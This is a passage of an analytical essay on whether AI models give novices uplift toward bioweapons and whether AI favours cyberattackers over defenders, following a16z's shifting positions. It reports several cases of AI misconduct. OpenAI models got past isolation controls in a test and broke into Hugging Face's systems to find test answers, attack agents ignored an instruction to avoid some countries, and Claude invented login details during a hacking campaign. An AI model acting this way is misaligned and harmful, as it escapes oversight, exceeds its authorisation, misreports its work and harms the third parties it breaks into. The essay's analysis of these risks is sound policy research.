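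These effects are large, but they were all measured on work done at a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices in a real laboratory. Their research group, Active Site, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests.

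For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received training in safety and in using language models, but none in the laboratory methods. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used a model.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core series of three tasks, against five (6.6%) without. Chance could easily explain this difference. The clearest sign of a benefit came in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. People with models also completed this task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

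Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards and estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower success rate with models) to 2.62. So the trial is good evidence against a fivefold increase for novices using mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a doubling. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, which left them only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

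### Why high test scores did not carry over to the laboratory

Specialists write the test questions in specialist language and include the details that matter. A beginner may not know which details matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues saw this problem even in written work, where models alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture for advice, and heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells.

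Biologists also rely on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill people learn by doing a task or watching someone else do it. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reported another cause besides a lack of tacit knowledge. Their analysis of the participants' conversations, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Better chatbots could correct that, though they would do little about a lack of tacit knowledge. The models of 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same kind of problem, so the trial is less reassuring about current models. Nobody will know how much the better advice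 helps until novices try it in the lab.

Other SecureBio scientists doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the people without models taught themselves to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected. But about 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though the laboratory was fully equipped and they did not have to obtain materials, which lends some support to the sceptics.

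All the 2025 and 2026 trials described here involved novices. A model might help a trained biologist more, because an expert can spot a bad answer and already has the practical skills. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). The company blocked them. The cases show that scientists make such requests, but not how much Claude helped. Scientists still disagree about the danger, and quite a few consider present safeguards sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review's Japanese article *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026).

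### Who should have to prove what?

Casado puts the burden of proof on those who want new rules. Ramaswamy defended this position in the January 2026 podcast by comparing AI to social media, whose harms he said nobody could have foreseen in 1998. He argued that people have to deal with risks as they emerge because risks are so hard to manage in the abstract.

That is sensible when the first harms are small enough to learn from. With an engineered epidemic, the first clear proof could be the catastrophe itself. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people is 1 in 1,000 without AI, and models double it. They would add 10,000 expected deaths a year. A rule that removed only a tenth of the added risk would save 1,000 lives a year on average, although in nearly every year it would seem to have achieved nothing. If models don't add to the risk, the rule saves nobody but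 still has costs.

These figures are invented, and the real ones are very uncertain. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. The risk rises less than the uplift, presumably because an attacker also needs intention, materials and a way to spread the disease. Such forecasts deserve caution because, before learning the trial's results, experts and practised forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with models would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share.

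Acting on a false alarm also does harm, and Casado worries that precautionary rules will slow medical innovation. He also said in January 2026 that another investor had just withdrawn an offer to a startup because of uncertainty about regulation, which would probably kill the company. He gave no name, and one case is little evidence of the total harm, but it is plausible that such uncertainty deters investors. If the alarm is false, a ban on open-weight models would do a great deal of harm, while a few weeks of testing before release would be a small burden for a large developer.

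Evidence also takes time to gather. Hong and colleagues published their results on models from summer 2025 in February 2026, and developers had released better models by then. If lawmakers wait for a completed trial, they will always be judging old models, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Sceptics can fairly answer that a warning about the next model is impossible to refute today. Testing each new model promptly would help with both problems, but testers would need funding and access to the models.

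The firm has moved some way towards this. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, published before the January 2026 podcast, suggests that Congress direct a technical federal office to test models for dangerous capabilities, including helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and evading human control. The office would consult independent experts, and the results would keep policy "based on evidence, not headlines". This is a change from June 2024, when Anjney Midha called such concerns largely science fiction.

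But a16z presents the office as only "one option". The roadmap doesn't require developers to hand over models before release, or specify what should happen if a model fails. Its proposed disclosures for developers include release dates, languages and intended uses, but not the results of safety tests. Casado wants evidence of marginal risk before any new rules, and an office without guaranteed access to new models might struggle to produce it in time.

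### A rule that does not depend on the answer

An attacker who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA as well as advice, and many laboratories order theirs from specialised manufacturers. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make these manufacturers screen their orders. The Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the letter, published the text in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026). Manufacturers would have to check each order for dangerous sequences, verify that the customer is legitimate and keep records so investigators could trace an attack. Makers of the machines that produce DNA would have similar duties. NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology and national security, counted 69 signatories to the letter that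 week.

According to the headline of *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the chief executives warned Congress that AI was making bioweapons too easy to create. The letter itself is more careful. Its signatories call the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed" and argue that the knowledge barriers could erode as models improve. They add that the case for screening DNA orders does not depend on any view of AI, since scientists recognised the danger of mail-order DNA decades ago.

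This helps explain why people who disagree about AI could sign it. Sayash Kapoor and Paul Graham both signed. Graham is a founder of Y Combinator, which had fought SB 1047. In their 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues had already suggested that the best place to stop an attack might be after someone obtains information.

Andreessen's warning about bootleggers applies here too. The rule would cost the AI companies almost nothing, and DNA manufacturers that already screen voluntarily would gain if their cheaper rivals had to do the same. These interests don't make screening a bad idea. Nobody from a16z is on the published list of signatories, although the proposal leaves AI developers alone, as the firm has usually asked lawmakers to do.

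## Does AI help cyberattackers more than defenders?

Evidence about cyberattacks is easier to collect than evidence about bioweapons, because criminals break into computer networks every day and security companies count the break-ins. Many attacks start from a *vulnerability*, a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's makers never intended. An *exploit* is a working method of using the flaw to get in, and a *patch* is an update that removes the flaw. A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers can use before a patch exists. AI can speed up finding flaws, writing exploits and writing patches, so it can help both attackers and defenders.

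### How the firm's account changed

In his June 2024 interview opposing SB 1047, Midha accepted that AI might let bad actors "increase the speed and scale of their attacks", but he said the basic methods of attack were the same. His examples all involved fooling people: spear phishing (deceptive messages written for a particular victim), deepfakes and misinformation. He did not mention breaking into software, which later became the main worry.

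By January 2026 a16z had published its federal roadmap, which went further and plainly described uplift. The firm wrote that AI allows "even those with minimal technical skills" to carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, which at the time only the most capable governments and criminal groups did. Yet in the same paragraph the firm concluded that AI "does not create net-new incremental risk", because it makes both attackers and defenders more capable.

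Jaikumar Ramaswamy repeated this symmetry argument on the a16z podcast *Cyber Resilience in an AI World*, with Anne Neuberger and Sam Jones. Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser to President Biden, was then advising a16z part-time. She later became a full-time partner and the firm's first head of global affairs, according to Axios' *Anne Neuberger joins a16z to lead global affairs*. Jones runs Method Security, a startup that builds automated systems for attack and defence.

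Neuberger said that AI "fundamentally transforms the threat landscape", because attackers can now search for weaknesses continuously and across many targets. When Ramaswamy asked what was new, she described attacks that adapt as they go and said that defenders without AI would lose to them. Jones said that AI had only sped up known techniques the year before, but had since become good at developing exploits and was helping to create new techniques. Both guests expected defence to improve too, but their answers are hard to reconcile with Midha's claim or the one in the roadmap.

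In an interview that a16z republished in April 2026, Marc Andreessen predicted that AI would soon expose every hidden security flaw and cause a short crisis. He expected coding agents to then repair the flaws.

By October the firm was treating the crisis as real. In *Patch or Die*, de la Garza and Lackey (2026) published a message that a16z's infrastructure team had just sent to the companies it invests in. They warned that attackers were finding and exploiting flaws "at a rate that has never been seen before". They suggested that companies consider doubling security's share of technology spending, typically about 10%, and delaying new products until they had patched every vulnerability. Less than two years earlier, Martin Casado had written that powerful models had barely changed the threat.

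On 5 November, Ezra and Zhang (2026) argued in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* that writing exploits had become cheap and quick in 2025 and 2026, while patching had not sped up. A week later, Neuberger published a defence plan for infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz proposes AI cyber defense for critical US operators* (2026), she wrote that AI was shortening the time between discovering a weakness and exploiting it, and that some industrial equipment cannot be updated without risking an outage.

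On 16 November, Lackey (2026) wrote in *The Dream of the 1990s Is Alive Again in Cybersecurity* that attackers' work was becoming "orders of magnitude faster, cheaper, and easier to repeat". He dated the change to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models. He expects internet worms, programs that copy themselves from one vulnerable computer to the next, to return because patching has not caught up. His evidence was conversations with security teams. EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz sees AI reviving an earlier era of cyberattacks* (2026) noted that he gave no figures for the increase.

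### Why gains on both sides need not cancel out

Suppose attackers need 30 days to build an exploit for a newly published flaw, and a hospital needs 40 days to install the patch. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. The table uses invented figures to show two ways AI could speed up both sides.

| Situation | Exploit ready | Patch installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Day 30 | Day 40 | 10 |
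| With AI, slow patching | Day 1 | Day 20 | 19 |
| With AI, fast patching | Day 1 | Day 5 | 4 |

With slow patching, the hospital saves 20 days but the attackers save 29, so it is exposed for nine days longer than before. With fast patching, the hospital saves 35 days and is safer. The symmetry argument fails because both sides gain in both cases, but the hospital is safer in only one of them.

The number of attackers also matters. If AI let three times as many people build exploits, four days of exposure could bring more attacks than ten days used to. The firm itself predicted in the roadmap that more people would be able to attack infrastructure.

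Neuberger's argument in the podcast is better because she gave a reason to expect one side to gain more. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard a whole network, and much of that work is still manual, so she thinks AI has more room to improve defence. But defenders could improve more than attackers and still be behind, and they first have to adopt the tools. Neuberger herself added the condition "if we can get our act together quickly".

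Her colleagues in the conversation explained why that may be difficult. Ramaswamy said criminals adopt AI without restrictions, while legal and reputational worries hold defenders back. Jones said nobody would put an off-the-shelf chatbot in charge of a critical security control, since even a low error rate adds up over many decisions. Attackers can tolerate far more errors, because a failed break-in usually does them little harm.

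The answer may also differ between finding flaws and exploiting them. Timothée Chauvin of the research group Epoch AI argues in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* (2026) that AI's ability to find flaws will eventually favour defence. People have only had time to search a small part of the world's software. If AI can search nearly all of it, developers can find and remove flaws before attackers use them. But Chauvin thinks AI's ability to write exploits mostly favours attackers, and he expected a difficult 2026 and 2027 because patches reach users slowly. His forecast is similar to Andreessen's, but he gives more attention to the delay.

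### What the models can do

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Anthropic also said that Claude had sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

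Sceptical security researchers replied that the hackers had relied mainly on ordinary, freely available tools, and that Anthropic had not published the technical traces others would need to check its account. Both criticisms are fair, and the first supports Midha's claim about methods, but it doesn't address the saving in labour, which was the report's main point. Some retellings exaggerated the case. Nesheiwat and Manning, for example, wrote in *Not Science Fiction* that a human "entered the loop only once".

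Models improved quickly after that. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was so good at hacking. According to Zvi's *Claude Mythos #2*, the company instead gave selected partners access, under the name Project Glasswing, so they could patch important software first. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier told readers to prepare for plentiful zero-day exploits and for attackers with capabilities that "far outstrip their skills".

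Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on a simulated attack against a corporate network. *The 'Mythos Moment'*, by profserious, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the attack from start to finish, after Mythos Preview. In February 2026, OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, "High" for cybersecurity, a rating it gives to models that could remove existing obstacles to carrying out attacks on a large scale. These results are strong evidence against the view that AI only helps criminals write better phishing emails.

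The critics are more convincing when they say that the flaws are familiar. Ahmad (2026), an academic at West Virginia University, points out that Mythos mostly found new examples of well-understood kinds of flaw. He writes that researchers were concerned instead about its speed and scale. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that outsiders could not judge Anthropic's chosen examples without knowing how often the model raised false alarms. Mythos was also likely to do worse on industrial controllers, medical devices and other software unlike its training data. This is somewhat reassuring, but an attacker who knows such equipment could supply some of the knowledge the model lacks.

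Whether the attacks are "new" therefore depends on what "new" means. A familiar kind of flaw in a program that experts had checked for years is still a new way into that program. By the usual definition of marginal risk, finding many more such flaws would add to the risk unless defenders could keep up.

### What has happened to real attacks

Ezra and Zhang open their article with an attack from the end of August 2026, which the security company GreyNoise investigated. One person directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management program used by schools and offices. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws published four days earlier, collected a list of targets and broke into the first real victim in under four hours. The next morning they got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents ignored an instruction to avoid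 28 countries.

That operator used a cheap open-weight model, so a rule that covered only the most expensive American models would not have stopped the attack. The case supports a16z's claims about the limits of such laws, but it is also strong evidence that models increase what one person can do.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. So Midha was right about the methods, and a16z's emphasis on better defence is sensible. But the rise also means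 that more organisations are coming under attack, including many that do not follow good practice.

Attackers were getting faster before they had AI agents. Ezra and Zhang cite figures from the security company Mandiant showing that the average time between the publication of a flaw and the first attack that uses it fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. In 2024 the average first attack came one day before publication, and in 2025 seven days before, because so many attackers were using zero-days. Professional criminals and government hackers caused most of the earlier decline. Ezra and Zhang don't blame AI for the whole trend, but they argue that it lets many more people attack before a patch is in place.

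By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 security flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and found that the share exploited by attackers had stayed near 1.4%.

That steady share shows that most of the new discoveries have not led to attacks. But at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws has more than doubled along with the total, from under 700 out of fewer than 50,000 to 1,400 out of 100,000. The figures don't show how much damage each one did, or how many of the attackers used AI.

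Ezra and Zhang describe a debate inside a16z about where this leads. Some colleagues feared that agents would exploit every published flaw within hours and go on to attack power grids and hospitals. Others pointed to Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits that caused similar alarm in 2003 but did not destroy the internet. Ezra and Zhang reply that people still had to write Metasploit's exploits, choose the targets and run the attacks, and that AI agents are starting to do those jobs.

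They expect outbreaks like those of 2017 rather than a general catastrophe. Those outbreaks came after somebody leaked a US National Security Agency exploit. The WannaCry program used it 59 days after Microsoft released a patch, and still disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts. NotPetya followed and caused more than $10 billion of damage, over twenty times the $500 million at which SB 1047 would have counted an attack on critical infrastructure as a critical harm.

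### Why repairs are slow

A developer can write a patch in an hour, but the people who run the software still have to learn about the patch, find the affected machines, test the patch and install it. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that a surge in the discovery of flaws could therefore put whole sectors at risk, especially hospitals and utilities that have few staff and can't easily switch off their systems.

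In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, AI found software flaws much faster than they were fixed. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of the flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed, though that share should grow because some of the reports were probably recent.

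*Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) collects figures on how long organisations take to fix software flaws. Verizon found that a full repair took a median of 43 days, and that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to exploit. Veracode put the average time to fix a flaw at 252 days in 2025, up from 171 five years earlier. The companies measured different things, so subtracting one figure from another would not give the days of exposure. But none of the figures suggests that defenders have sped up as much as attackers.

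Installing patches faster has its own risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Some equipment never gets a patch. The industrial security company Dragos found that about a quarter of the warnings published about industrial systems in 2025 came with no patch or other remedy. It also judged that only 2% of industrial flaws needed immediate action, which supports those who are less worried about AI-enabled attacks.

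In October 2026, attackers raised the temperature of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets in one night, mostly through controllers that no longer received updates. Andreessen had predicted in April that AI agents would rewrite the software in badly made connected devices. His colleagues Ezra and Zhang are less hopeful, and want other equipment to block attacks before they reach a device that nobody can patch. Hosting companies used this approach in October to filter attacks on two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, but between 2.6 and 4.4 million PHP installations had no such protection.

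### What the firm still recommends

a16z changed its description of the threat but mostly kept its remedies. Midha wanted investment in defensive AI and action against malicious users. In the roadmap, a16z proposed antitrust exceptions so that AI companies could share information about misuse, simpler rules for banks that want to use defensive AI, and government purchases of such tools. In October 2026, Neuberger launched a nonprofit to give tools and training to public institutions such as schools and rural hospitals (Neuberger, 2026, *Introducing Securing America’s Infrastructure Foundation*). The nonprofit addresses a weakness in the symmetry argument, which is that the organisations that most need defensive AI often cannot afford it.

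Neuberger's November plan would require more of infrastructure companies. According to EconoTimes, their chief executives would have to take control systems off the public internet, contain critical weaknesses by an agreed deadline, and show that they could run essential services by hand for 72 hours. She also wants legal protection for companies that share sensitive information. AI developers would help equipment makers build software replicas of physical systems to test fixes. The firm is thus willing to place strict demands on the operators of power grids and hospitals, but prefers not to place them on the makers of AI models.

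OpenAI has gone further on developers' duties. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosting services and users of AI to secure the systems they control. It also supports testing models before release. It describes the present as a "defender's window", in which defenders have an advantage that may not last.

During an internal test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Zhang and Colby (2026) explain in *The New Security Agenda*, an a16z newsletter, that the models were looking for the answers to their tests. Midha's remedy of pursuing malicious users would not have helped, because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

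The US government has taken on part of the defensive work. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls on the government to help companies find and patch flaws and to act as a clearinghouse for priorities and guidance. The paper says a White House executive order of June 2026 begins to set out the clearinghouse role. Both kinds of help fit well with a16z's programme because they place no new burden on startups.

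The firm also invests in security companies, which gain customers when people fear attacks. Ezra and Zhang subtitled their second article "Six generational opportunities we see", and Lackey wrote that the firm was excited about startups that help businesses patch faster. So a16z now has a reason to stress the danger, just as its AI investments gave it a reason to downplay it in 2024. Mandiant, GreyNoise and VulnCheck also sell security, but the British agency, which doesn't, found the same rise in faster and cheaper attacks.

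Rules on models can hamper defensive tools, as a16z says. A model that refuses every request to write an exploit is little use to someone testing their own network, and Lackey mentions products that offer testers specially trained models without such refusals. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic worked around the problem by giving defenders a capable model before attackers could have it. That works only while the developer controls access. Once a model with similar abilities has open weights, attackers and defenders can download it on the same day, but a hospital still has to install patches before it is protected.
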